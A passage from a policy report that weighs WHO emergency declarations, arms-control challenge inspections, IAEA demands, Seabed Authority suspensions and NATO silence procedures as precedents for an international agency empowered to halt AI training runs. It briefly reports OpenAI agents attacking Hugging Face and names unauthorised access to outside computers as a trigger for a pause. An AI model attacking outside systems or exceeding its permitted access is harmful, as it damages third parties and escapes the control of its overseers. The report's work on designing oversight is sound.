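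The amendments they adopted in June 2024 instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by an infectious disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a faster and fairer international response that involves the whole of government and society. The new level took effect in September 2025, as *Ebola preparedness in Sierra Leone during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus emergency* notes. In May 2026, Tedros found that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

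A higher level makes it easier to distinguish a global catastrophe from a serious regional epidemic. It doesn't help an official who has an alarming signal and weak evidence, which was the problem in January 2020. Defenders of the single threshold can reply that governments might ignore a lower alert, as many ignored the full one that February.

Declaring a pandemic emergency does not make the recommendations binding, because they are still defined as advice. The United States nevertheless rejected the amendments in July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its health department claimed that they would allow the WHO to order lockdowns and travel restrictions, which the text does not support. The rejection was lawful because new health regulations bind every WHO member except those that opt out in time. This procedure allows the rules to change without a new treaty, but any government can refuse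 the changes.

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. When it joined in 1948, it agreed to give a year's notice and pay its dues in full if it withdrew. By May 2026 the year had passed, but the country still owed about $260 million and the WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). Diplomats seemed content to leave the country's status unclear. By then the WHO had lost about 21 percent of its budget and hundreds of jobs.

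The US withdrawal from the WHO is a problem for proposals to give an AI agency binding powers. The WHO could only give advice, yet the United States, its largest contributor, still left, partly over fears that the WHO threatened national sovereignty. An agency that could stop an American training run would give the United States a much stronger reason to leave.

### Pressure on the person who decides

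Critics often argue that a Director-General who depends on governments for election and funding will be reluctant to offend them. The emails from 2014 support this. Many also accused Tedros of deferring to China in January 2020, although the split in his committee gave him a defensible reason to wait.

The health ministers of the member states elect the Director-General for five years and can re-elect him once. Tedros did not overrule his committee before May 2022, when he won re-election to a second and last term. Two months later he overruled it on mpox, and in 2026 he acted before it had met. He may have felt freer because he could not run again, but he had also seen the criticism of the COVID-19 delay, and one official's career is too little evidence to separate the two explanations. Still, the pattern is a reason for an AI agency to give its director-general a single, longer term instead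 of the renewable one in MIRI's draft.

The committee gives the Director-General some protection against pressure. He can cite the experts' support if he acts, and he has to explain himself in public if he ignores their warning. But the committee can equally give a timid official an excuse not to act. In 2019 it was hard to blame Tedros for waiting, because the experts had told him to wait.

### The price of reporting an outbreak

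A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism. In November 2021 South African scientists announced that they had found the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for having good laboratories.

In 2026, the WHO said in its first statement on the outbreak that no country should close its borders. Within days the United States had barred nationals of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan from entering. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days, referring explicitly to the football World Cup. Völkerrechtsblog argues that such blanket restrictions are hard to reconcile with Article 43 and discourage governments from reporting the next outbreak.

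The committee's fears in 2019 were clearly reasonable, because every government learns at once from a declaration which country to avoid. The WHO's defenders can reply, with some justification, that its recommendations usually oppose such restrictions, that some governments would impose them after any frightening news, and that an early declaration may even reduce panic if it comes with clear advice. The WHO's right to use unofficial reports is a better safeguard, because a government gains less from hiding an outbreak if foreign doctors are likely to reveal it anyway.

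AI developers face the same incentive. If the first company to report a strange result loses months of work while its competitors carry on, the others will learn to keep quiet. An agency could reduce this problem by applying a short pause to every company that runs a similar model, though this would stop more harmless work. It could also treat concealment much more severely than the incident itself. It would still need its own sources of information, such as inspectors and whistleblowers.

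### From an alarm to a halt

The most useful thing for an AI agency to copy is probably the order of events in May 2026, when one official acted on strong but incomplete evidence, published his reasons and heard from outside experts within two days. The rule against postponing the committee's meeting would be just as useful. In the earlier example of a disputed American training run, the United States could explain itself to the experts during the pause but could not keep the run going by asking for more time.

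Other parts of the system are too slow for AI or rely too much on being able to check evidence independently. A consultation of up to 48 hours is tolerable for a virus that takes days to make people ill. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, so a two-day consultation could have lasted through most of the attack. Outbreak investigators can also send blood samples from several patients to different laboratories, whereas the equivalent evidence for an AI incident may be a single company's logs.

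The Director-General's independence is the hardest part to transfer to an AI agency. States let one person overrule the experts partly because his recommendations are not binding. If they were, governments would probably have insisted on an Executive Board vote so that they could block him. States are therefore more likely to let the head of an AI agency halt work alone if the orders last only a short time and member states must confirm them.

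A non-binding declaration could still stop a training run if national law gave it that effect. Congress, for example, could require American companies to pause for 72 hours any run that the agency's director-general named, unless a federal court lifted the pause sooner. China could pass a similar law. The director-general would then need no authority over either government, just as the WHO needed none over the governments that had signed vaccine contracts before 2009. This would be easier to negotiate than a treaty with binding orders. But either country could repeal its law or exempt projects it considered vital to national security, which may be the projects the other country fears most.

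## Urgent inspections under the chemical weapons, test-ban and nuclear regimes

The WHO's Director-General can act alone because his advice isn't binding. Arms-control treaties bind governments, and some let an agency send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice. Such an inspection is urgent, intrusive and unwelcome, but it isn't a halt, since a factory can keep running during it. Governments have agreed on two opposite voting rules for these inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless its executive council stops it, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires its executive council to approve one.

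### Twelve hours to stop a chemical weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees it. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. Under the red-light rule in Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the OPCW's council decide within 12 hours that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Doubts about the evidence are not enough to stop it. The director-general prepares the inspection while the council debates, and the debate may not delay it.

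Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the council's 41 members, which rounds up to 31. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain, but the threshold stays at 31 because the article counts all members. The inspection then goes ahead if any nine of the 39 vote against stopping it, abstain or miss the meeting. Western states hold ten of the seats, so if one of them accuses a council member from another region, the other nine are enough to prevent the council from stopping the inspection.

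A 2020 vote on Syria illustrates how high this threshold is. The council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The same majority would be two votes short of stopping an inspection.

Most safeguards against abuse apply after the inspectors have gone in. Beforehand, the accusing state must explain its suspicion in the request, and neither state's nationals may join the team. Afterwards, the council considers whether the accusing state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. A government with the support of nine others can therefore force an inspection on a weak pretext, but it has to defend itself once everybody has read the inspectors' report.

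The two draft AI treaties would instead require their councils to approve each inspection. If the book's 15-member council adopted the red-light rule, it would take 12 votes to stop an inspection, and an accuser with two allies could be sure of getting one. Under the same rule, a dispute between the United States and China would leave no one entitled to vote in MIRI's two-country council, so every request would succeed.

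### From the request to the door

The inspectors still need time to get into the site. The table gives the latest lawful time for each step at a site the accused state has never declared, assuming the team lands as early as the rules allow. The times come from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

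| Hours after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| 12 | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and the team lands |
| 24 | The accused state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | It accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes another |
| 48 | It brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 120 | It lets them in |
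| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The accused state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it may not learn which site the accuser means until it gets that notice. Under the annex, the journey should take "the minimum time possible" but has no deadline, so any delay on the way pushes back the later steps.

Disputes about the boundary account for most of the wait. The accused state can propose a wider boundary than the accuser did, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the wider one applies. At a declared chemical plant there is much less to dispute, and the state must let inspectors in within about 39 hours of the request. A government therefore gets 120 hours to open an undeclared site, about three times as long as for a declared one. That may be quick enough to find traces of nerve agent in the soil,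 but a six-day AI training run would be almost over.

While they wait, the inspectors can photograph and search departing vehicles and take air and soil samples within 50 metres of the boundary. They may not search people or private cars. This gap is small if they are looking for a tank of chemicals, but somebody could carry a model's weights out on a drive in a pocket or send them over a network.

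Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the accused state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computer systems, limit the analysis of samples to certain chemicals, and let inspectors into only a share of the buildings, which they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides has nothing to do with the suspected breach, and it may not use these rights to conceal a breach. At an AI data centre, logging off the computers would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see. An AI treaty would need a different compromise, such as letting inspectors run agreed tests on the company's machines without copying anything.

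### Thirty votes for a nuclear test inspection

The test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, applies a green-light rule, meaning that an inspection needs approval before it can go ahead. Inspectors would look for evidence of a nuclear explosion. A state requesting an inspection may rely on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, lawfully obtained technical intelligence, or both.

The US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty sets out the timetable. The director-general passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, even if the accuser had to correct the request in the meantime. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favour, and the inspectors must then arrive in the country within six days of the request. The council does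 not have to wait for the explanation, so the accused state gains little by withholding it.

The accusing state needs 30 votes to start an inspection, but once under way the inspection continues by default. The inspectors report to the council within 25 days of the inspection's approval and then carry on unless a majority of all members, which is 26, votes within 72 hours to stop them. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection beyond 60 days each require 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors themselves recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless 34 members vote to continue. An AI agency could likewise make a halt hard to approve but easier to continue, or the reverse.

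Penalties for abusive inspection requests are harsher under the test-ban treaty than in the chemical weapons regime. According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, if a state makes an abusive request, the council can make it pay and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

### What an abstention does

Governments often abstain when they do not want to offend either side. The effect depends on which way the vote runs.

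| | Chemical weapons | Test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Members who can vote if both states sit on the council | 39 | 49 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| An abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |

If the chemical weapons council voted 30 to 2 to stop an inspection, with 7 abstentions, the inspection would still go ahead because the motion would be one vote short. If the test-ban council voted 29 to 2 to approve an inspection, with 18 abstentions, the inspection would not take place. Both motions would fail despite winning almost all the votes cast, because abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

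Far fewer abstentions can matter too. About 22 percent of the chemical weapons council abstained in a 2020 vote on Syria. If the same share of the 49 eligible members abstained in the test-ban council, the other 38 would vote, and the accuser would need 30 of them to agree. That is 79 percent of the votes cast, although the treaty requires only 30 of the council's 51 members.

The accused state's diplomats would probably find it easier to persuade a government to abstain than to vote against an inspection. Enough abstentions can block an inspection under the test-ban rule, but under the chemical weapons rule the diplomats must persuade 31 governments to vote against it within 12 hours. Some delegates may need longer than that to get instructions from home.

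### Why the negotiators chose opposite rules

The chemical weapons rule grew out of a 1984 United States proposal for inspections that no country could refuse. The Soviet Union surprised many Western officials by accepting the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at American bases, and by 1991 the United States itself wanted longer delays before inspections and managed access.

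The drafters tried to satisfy both concerns in the convention's final text. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiations wrote that challenge inspections should give the greatest possible assurance that states complied, protect the inspected state's sovereign rights, and prevent abuse. Negotiators had not reached consensus on a few issues, including some details of the inspections, so he had to propose solutions himself. The twelve-hour vote seems meant mainly to prevent abuse, since it lets the council reject an absurd request without judging whether the accused state is guilty.

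The test-ban negotiators considered this model and rejected it. Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts the dispute. The United States and most Western delegations wanted a red-light rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the council objected. They feared that evidence would disappear during a slow vote. Xenon-133, one of the gases the monitoring stations detect, loses half its radioactivity in about five days. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several other countries feared that inspections would be used to harass them and spy on their military sites. They wanted a green-light rule, under which a majority of two thirds or three quarters would have to approve an inspection.

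Australia proposed linking the voting rule to the evidence. If the treaty's monitoring stations had detected something, an inspection would go ahead unless two thirds of the council voted against it. If the accuser relied only on its own intelligence, two thirds would have to vote in favour. Iran proposed allowing only the stations' data as evidence, and letting a short first inspection go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Both countries wanted to require a two-thirds vote in favour before a more intrusive second phase. Neither proposal won enough support, but Australia's idea would suit an AI agency that got some of its evidence from monitoring equipment and some from rival governments.

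In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed approval by a simple majority, or 26 of 51 votes. The American delegation said it could accept this. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that sending inspectors was a matter of substance and should require two thirds, or 34 votes. The two countries settled on 30, the midpoint, after talks in August. Ramaker had declared the negotiations over in June, so he presented the change as one of several procedural corrections.

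China had more influence over the test-ban treaty than over the chemical weapons convention. The convention could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, but the test ban needed ratification by 44 named states, including China. Sha made clear that China could not sign without a concession on inspections. An AI treaty would give both China and the United States similar leverage. The rule for an emergency halt may therefore depend more on what the less willing of the two will sign than on which rule would work best.

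### Nobody has requested a challenge inspection

In July 2025, the OPCW director-general's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection or used the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks since the convention took effect in 1997. As far as public reports show, this was still true in late 2026.

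Most members may comply, which could explain the absence of requests, but Syria was hiding weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions after the Assad government fell. Governments have also accused others of breaking the convention without asking for an inspection, as the United States did with Iran, and Cuba did with the United States over its Guantánamo Bay base. The procedure may still have deterred other states from cheating, though nobody can measure that from the absence of requests.

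The political consequences of requesting a challenge inspection are a more plausible deterrent than the voting rule, which is unlikely to deter states because an accuser needs so few allies. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that challenge inspections were originally conceived as dramatic, high-profile measures of last resort. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it.

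On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, Syria, killing about 43 people, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets. Since they were willing to bomb Syria, they cannot have been very worried about offending it, so embarrassment cannot explain why they didn't request a challenge inspection.

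Member states had easier alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW had already set up special missions in Syria, and it has also sent teams to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine under other arrangements. According to the director-general's report, member states asked for these operations instead. Special missions are less confrontational, but they depend more on the host government's cooperation and can be slow. Inspectors reached the attack site in Douma two weeks after the attack. In 2025 the OPCW and the new Syrian authorities postponed a visit to a suspected site because it was not safe. Syria supplied the necessary information on 4 January 2026, and the visit began 23 days later (OPCW, 2026). A challenge inspection might have met the same dangers, so the choice of procedure may not explain all of this delay.

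Most of the special missions date from 2013 or later, so they cannot explain why nobody requested a challenge inspection in the first sixteen years. In the 1992 note, the chairman expected routine inspections of the chemical industry to keep the need for challenge inspections "to a minimum", which suggests another reason for that period. Routine inspections and the political consequences of requesting a challenge inspection probably explain much of the early record, while special missions probably explain most of the later one.

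Practical obstacles probably deterred few accusers, but they would slow down a real inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the airport or other entry point for inspectors that the convention requires. Members must also provide visas valid for at least two years, but 49 had issued only shorter ones or given no adequate answer, and a twelve-hour notice period is of little use if inspectors have to wait for visas.

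We can't yet tell from the test-ban treaty whether a green-light rule works better, because the treaty is still not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, the monitoring stations detected the explosions, but no state could request an inspection.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

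Under its standard safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection without one government accusing another, if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate. The state must agree before inspectors can visit additional locations. But the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay.

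North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more than once, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the process. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused later that month, claiming that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

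On 25 February, after seeing the photographs, the Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea one month to allow it. On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis of its agreement with the IAEA. The Board moved the deadline to 31 March. On 1 April it found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions and China one of the two against.

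On 11 May, 91 days after Blix's request, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and the agreement postponed the dispute over the two sites for years. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

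Blix used his power to demand a special inspection within ten months of North Korea's agreement taking effect, while no state has used its right to demand a challenge inspection since that right took effect in 1997. Blix's demand is only one case, and he had laboratory results as well as photographs from a powerful member state, but it suggests that an AI agency should not rely on rival governments to trigger inspections. Directors General have been more cautious since then. The IAEA has not publicly demanded another special inspection from an unwilling state, even though Syria refused it further access for years after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

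Neither voting rule would have solved the problem in North Korea. Blix already had the support of four fifths of the Board, and under a red-light rule North Korea would only have turned his inspectors away sooner. The refusal alerted other governments, which helped bring about the negotiations that froze the plutonium programme. But North Korea faced no immediate penalty for refusing, and it did not have to stop its nuclear work while diplomats argued. The draft AI treaties would require unverified hardware to be shut down, which would give a state more to lose by refusing inspection, but a state could refuse to enforce that rule too.

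## The International Seabed Authority's power to suspend mining operations

The International Seabed Authority can order a private company to stop work, whereas an arms inspection lets the suspected work continue. The Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Companies need a contract with it even to explore for polymetallic nodules, the lumps of metal-rich rock that lie there. If their work threatens serious harm to the marine environment, the Authority's 36-member council can suspend it. This power is probably the closest legal precedent for an AI halt, although the council appears never to have used it.

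### From the experts to the council

Under Article 162(2)(w) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the council can issue emergency orders requiring a company to suspend or adjust its operations. The procedure normally involves the Legal and Technical Commission, which has at least 15 experts. Governments nominate them, the council elects them, and none may have a financial interest in seabed mining. Under Article 165, the commission can recommend an emergency order, which the council must consider "on a priority basis". Neither article sets a deadline (United Nations, *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*).

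Wolfrum (1995) observed that many of the Authority's decisions need two bodies, one to propose and one to decide. Emergency orders may be an exception, because Article 162 does not require the council to wait for a recommendation. Under the Authority's exploration regulations, the council must consider the commission's advice but need not follow it. The council could therefore probably order a halt that the commission opposed, but it is less clear whether it could act before the commission had met.

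The council also needs less proof in an emergency. It can close an area to commercial mining only when "substantial evidence" indicates a risk of serious harm, but Article 162 sets no such condition for emergency orders.

### How the thirty-day limit disappeared

Under the original Article 161(8), an emergency order needed three quarters of the votes cast, including those of a majority of the council's members. The order lasted no more than 30 days unless the council confirmed it by consensus, meaning without any formal objection. So 27 governments could have stopped a mine, but an objection from one government could have let it restart after 30 days. The two AI treaty drafts have a similar 30-day limit.

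The order could have lapsed before the council finished seeking consensus. The council's president had 14 days to find out whether anyone objected and three more to set up a conciliation committee, which then had 14 days to report. Those periods add up to 31 days, one day longer than the order could last.

This rule never took effect. Industrialised countries disliked the convention's mining provisions, and governments rewrote them in an Implementation Agreement in July 1994, before the convention came into force that November. Section 3 of the Agreement's annex, available on EUR-Lex, contains the new voting rule.

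| | 1982 convention | Since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a vote | No duty to seek consensus | The council must exhaust all efforts to reach consensus |
| Votes needed if all 36 members vote | 27 | 24 |
| Fewest votes that could be enough, with no abstentions | 19 | 13 |
| Who can block an order if all members vote | Any 10 members | Any 13 members, or a majority of one chamber |
| Time limit | 30 days, unless confirmed by consensus | None |

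The limit no longer applies because the Agreement cancelled all of subparagraph 161(8)(c), which contained it. The negotiators may not have been thinking of emergency orders, but they did not replace the limit. An order now appears to last until the council lifts it.

The chambers are groups of members with a shared economic interest. Four seats belong to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to leading investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form the fourth chamber. Three of the four investor governments could therefore block an order against a mining company even if the other 33 members supported it. Neither text bars the state that sponsors the company from voting. Lifting an order would presumably require the same kind of vote, so three governments might also be able to keep a mine shut.

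UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement gave U.S. Permanent seat in Council of international seabed authority* describes the chambers as a way to protect minority interests under majority rule, an approach the Nixon administration had advocated in 1970. They do protect minorities, but in an emergency the minority may be the governments that would lose money from a halt. The council may also postpone a decision whenever it seems that more negotiation could produce consensus, with no exception for emergencies.

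Getting permission to start work is much easier than getting work stopped. If the commission recommends a company's plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead. Inaction also lets a company continue working when somebody wants it to stop.

### Ninety days on one official's authority

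The council is not in permanent session, so regulation 33 of the Authority's rules on exploring for nodules lets its head, the Secretary-General, act before the council does (International Seabed Authority, 2013). A company must promptly report any incident that threatens serious harm, but the Secretary-General can also act on information from others. He alerts the commission, the council and all member states. Until the council acts, he must take whatever temporary measures are practical and reasonable to contain the harm.

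These measures need no vote. They last at most 90 days and end sooner if the council meets and decides what to do. The regulation does not state whether the Secretary-General may renew them, and the AI drafts have the same gap.

The Authority's power to stop a company comes largely from the company's contract. Under the standard terms, every company agrees to obey the council's emergency orders and the Secretary-General's temporary measures, including an instruction to suspend work immediately. The Authority can therefore give orders directly to a private company, while most international agencies have to ask a state to do it. An AI agency that licensed large training runs could write the same duty into each licence.

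If a company disobeys an order, the council can take emergency measures itself, or arrange for others to take them, and bill the company. Before testing its mining equipment, a company must guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly, or that the council can act in its place. Its contingency plan must also include periodic emergency exercises.

Each private company also needs a sponsoring state, which accepts responsibility for ensuring that the company follows the rules. If the company fails to provide the guarantee, the sponsor must make it do so or help the Authority to respond. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, listed this among sponsoring states' direct obligations in a 2011 advisory opinion. But a sponsor as small as Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, could hardly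 pay for a major emergency operation several kilometres deep in the Pacific.

The council can also bring a case before the chamber against a company that breaks the rules, and a company can argue there that an order exceeded the Authority's powers or violated its contract. The judges may not substitute their own judgement for the Authority's on matters within its discretion. Under Article 18 of the convention's Annex III, the Authority cannot enforce an ordinary suspension until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies, but an emergency order can take effect before then, and the company has to stop work while it challenges the order.

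If the Authority acts wrongfully, it must pay the company for the actual damage. This gives companies some protection against a careless halt, but fear of a large claim could also make a Secretary-General hesitate. An AI agency would face the same problem on a larger scale, since a wrongful pause could idle hardware worth billions of dollars. The agency might limit compensation to cases of bad faith or gross negligence.

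### What counts as serious harm

Under the 2013 regulations, serious harm is any effect that "represents a significant adverse change in the marine environment". The Authority judges this by its own rules, which it must base on internationally recognised standards. The definition contains no figure for how much change is significant.

In practice, the definition of serious harm could decide more cases than the council's voting rule. Mining nodules always does some damage, because machines remove the hard surfaces on which some animals live and stir up clouds of sediment. The council could stop almost any mine on its first day if stripping a single square kilometre counts as serious harm, but it might wait years for proof if the damage has to spread far beyond the mining area.

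Measuring a change also requires knowing what the seabed was like before, and the companies gather this baseline data themselves under their contracts. *Charting the Deep* (2025) reports that companies have provided or sponsored most of what is known about the environment in the mining area, and that few of the checks on this information are independent. An AI treaty could reduce disputes by naming specific events that justify a pause, such as a model gaining access to outside computers without permission. Staff could check for such an event in hours, but they could argue for weeks over whether a model's behaviour was "worrisome".

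### Emergency measures against a protest

In November 2023, Secretary-General Michael Lodge used regulation 33 to protect a mining company from protesters. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc (NORI), a subsidiary of Canada's The Metals Company, was studying how part of the Pacific seabed had changed since a mining test a year earlier. Greenpeace boats and kayaks began to obstruct its ship on 23 November, and activists climbed aboard two days later. A partner company said the activists also pressed the emergency stop on the ship's lifting frame.

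According to the International Seabed Authority's *Second Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024), NORI notified Lodge at 13:00 Jamaican time on 25 November and sent him photographs and other recordings the next afternoon. He asked Greenpeace for its account that evening and received a reply before noon on 27 November. Greenpeace received his measures at 22:13 that night, 57 hours after NORI's first notice. Lodge did not attempt a full investigation because he thought there was no time for one.

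The Secretary-General called on the protesters to stay at least 500 metres from the ship and on those aboard not to interfere with it. He also asked the Netherlands, where Greenpeace's ship was registered, to consider taking action. The seven measures appear in the International Seabed Authority's *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures in response to NORI-D* (2023).

Regulation 33 covers incidents that result from a company's own activities, so a protest against those activities fits poorly. Lodge argued that ignoring the safety distance could cause a collision and so harm the environment. The Dutch government replied that regulation 33 was not meant for such events, and Greenpeace called Lodge's measures "void". An Amsterdam court ordered the activists off the ship on 30 November, but it refused to impose the 500-metre zone and doubted that the measures were binding.

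In the International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2023), Lodge partly accepted the court's point. He explained that his measures were not emergency orders, which only the council could issue, and admitted that they had not been enough to let NORI continue its work. Greenpeace left on 4 December, the day he sent the report to the council.

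If the protest had continued, the measures would have expired on 25 February 2024, about three weeks before the council's next regular session. The council could have called a special session, but an agency that relies on temporary orders should meet often enough that no order expires before the next meeting.

Lodge showed that one official can hear both sides and decide within two and a half days. But he had a contract only with NORI, and the people he wanted to restrain had never agreed to obey him. The case also shows how a company might use an emergency power for its own benefit. An AI developer could ask an agency to act against protesters or a whistleblower on the grounds that they were endangering a sensitive facility. A treaty could prevent this by allowing emergency orders only against the developer's own work.

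### The unfinished rules for commercial mining

The 2013 regulations cover exploration, and the council is still negotiating rules for commercial mining. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2025) combined several rounds of proposals into a revised text. A 2019 draft would have let an inspector order a company to suspend mining for a set period if the mining posed a threat of serious harm, and would have required companies to suspend production themselves when necessary to prevent such harm. Negotiators have revised the text repeatedly since then, so the final rules may differ.

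An inspector with this power could act much faster than the Secretary-General, and long before the council had scheduled a meeting. MIRI's AI treaty does not clearly give its on-site inspectors this power.

Adopting the mining rules requires consensus, because the 1994 Agreement kept that requirement. One government can therefore block a rule giving inspectors the power to stop a mine, even though two thirds of the council could stop the same mine by emergency order. Several governments have denied that they must adopt the rules by the end of the year, according to Greenpeace's *Governments are not powerless in the face of deep sea miners colluding*.

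### The American route around the Authority

The United States never joined the convention, and a US law from 1980 allows its government to license seabed mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. The Metals Company's American subsidiary then applied for permission to mine part of the Pacific where the group already holds an exploration contract from the Authority, as Creamer Media's *Seabed regulators will scrutinise mining firms seeking US licences* reports.

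Leticia Carvalho, Lodge's successor, responded that the Authority has exclusive control over all activities on the international seabed, according to Eco-Business' *Seabed authority raises concern over unilateral actions by mining firm*. That is a strong reading of the convention, which the United States has not agreed to be bound by. If the American subsidiary began mining under a US permit and caused serious harm, the council could issue an emergency order, but neither the company nor its government would have agreed to obey it.

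The Authority has more influence over the group's other subsidiaries, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, because they hold its contracts and their sponsors belong to the convention. In July 2025 the council asked Carvalho to gather information on companies that might be breaking their contracts. Greenpeace submitted evidence about both subsidiaries, and the inquiry was still running in March 2026, according to Medianet (2026). The council has nevertheless extended NORI's exploration contract, which Greenpeace condemned as a dangerous precedent. The council may have wanted to keep its remaining influence over the group, since NORI would have had less reason to cooperate without a contract. But threatening to end a contract is less effective if the company can get a permit elsewhere and the council renews the contract anyway.

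The 1994 Agreement was partly meant to bring in the United States. Besides creating the chambers, it reserved a council seat for the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect, if that country wanted one. The United States still stayed out, and the other members were left with a voting rule that lets three investor governments block a halt. Countries drafting an AI treaty might face the same demand from Washington or Beijing, and could make any such concession conditional on that country ratifying the treaty.

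Members of an AI treaty would have one advantage over the Authority, because they could control advanced chips and chip factories, as MIRI proposes. This would limit a departing company's next training run, though they could not stop one on chips it already owned. The Authority controls neither the ships a mining company would need after leaving its system nor the governments that might license it.

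## Silence procedures and written votes at the United Nations

Under a silence procedure, a text passes if no member objects before a deadline. This can produce consensus within days, whereas the Seabed Authority has spent years seeking consensus on its mining rules. When the pandemic closed United Nations meeting rooms in 2020, the General Assembly made decisions by silence procedure and the Security Council voted in writing. A Security Council committee also uses a silence procedure to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. This use is closer to an AI halt than the General Assembly's, because it restricts a named person who has no part in the decision.

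### How NATO decides without voting

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus. FOI's *NATO decision-making* (2024) explains that this practice covers everything from broad strategy to staff management, although NATO's founding treaty doesn't require it. If the ambassadors don't need to meet, the Secretary General or a committee chair can send every member a draft and a deadline. According to National Defense University (2003), a government that objects must tell NATO's staff in writing before the deadline, and the draft then normally goes back for more negotiation. If no government objects in time, the draft becomes NATO's decision.

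Every member therefore has a veto, but using it takes some effort and may embarrass the objecting government. NATO does not normally publish the names of objectors, although they often leak. A government that mildly dislikes a proposal may prefer to let the deadline pass.

Greece did something similar in 1999, when NATO was preparing to bomb Serbia over Kosovo. Most Greeks opposed the war. The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that every ally knew how uncomfortable Greece was with going to war. The Greek government was able to let the war go ahead by not objecting, without having to vote for it.

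The silence procedure works less well when a government strongly opposes a text. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, NATO's Secretary General used it for a proposal to start planning the defence of Turkey. France, Belgium and Germany broke the silence. The other allies then took the proposal to a defence committee on which France did not sit, and reached agreement there six days later. An AI agency could not easily bypass an objector this way, because the country it most wanted to leave out would usually be the one hosting the dangerous run.

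The procedure also gives the drafter considerable influence. Members can suggest changes beforehand, but once the silence period begins they must accept the whole draft or break the silence. The drafter usually picks the deadline too, and a busy foreign ministry may miss one that falls on a Sunday.

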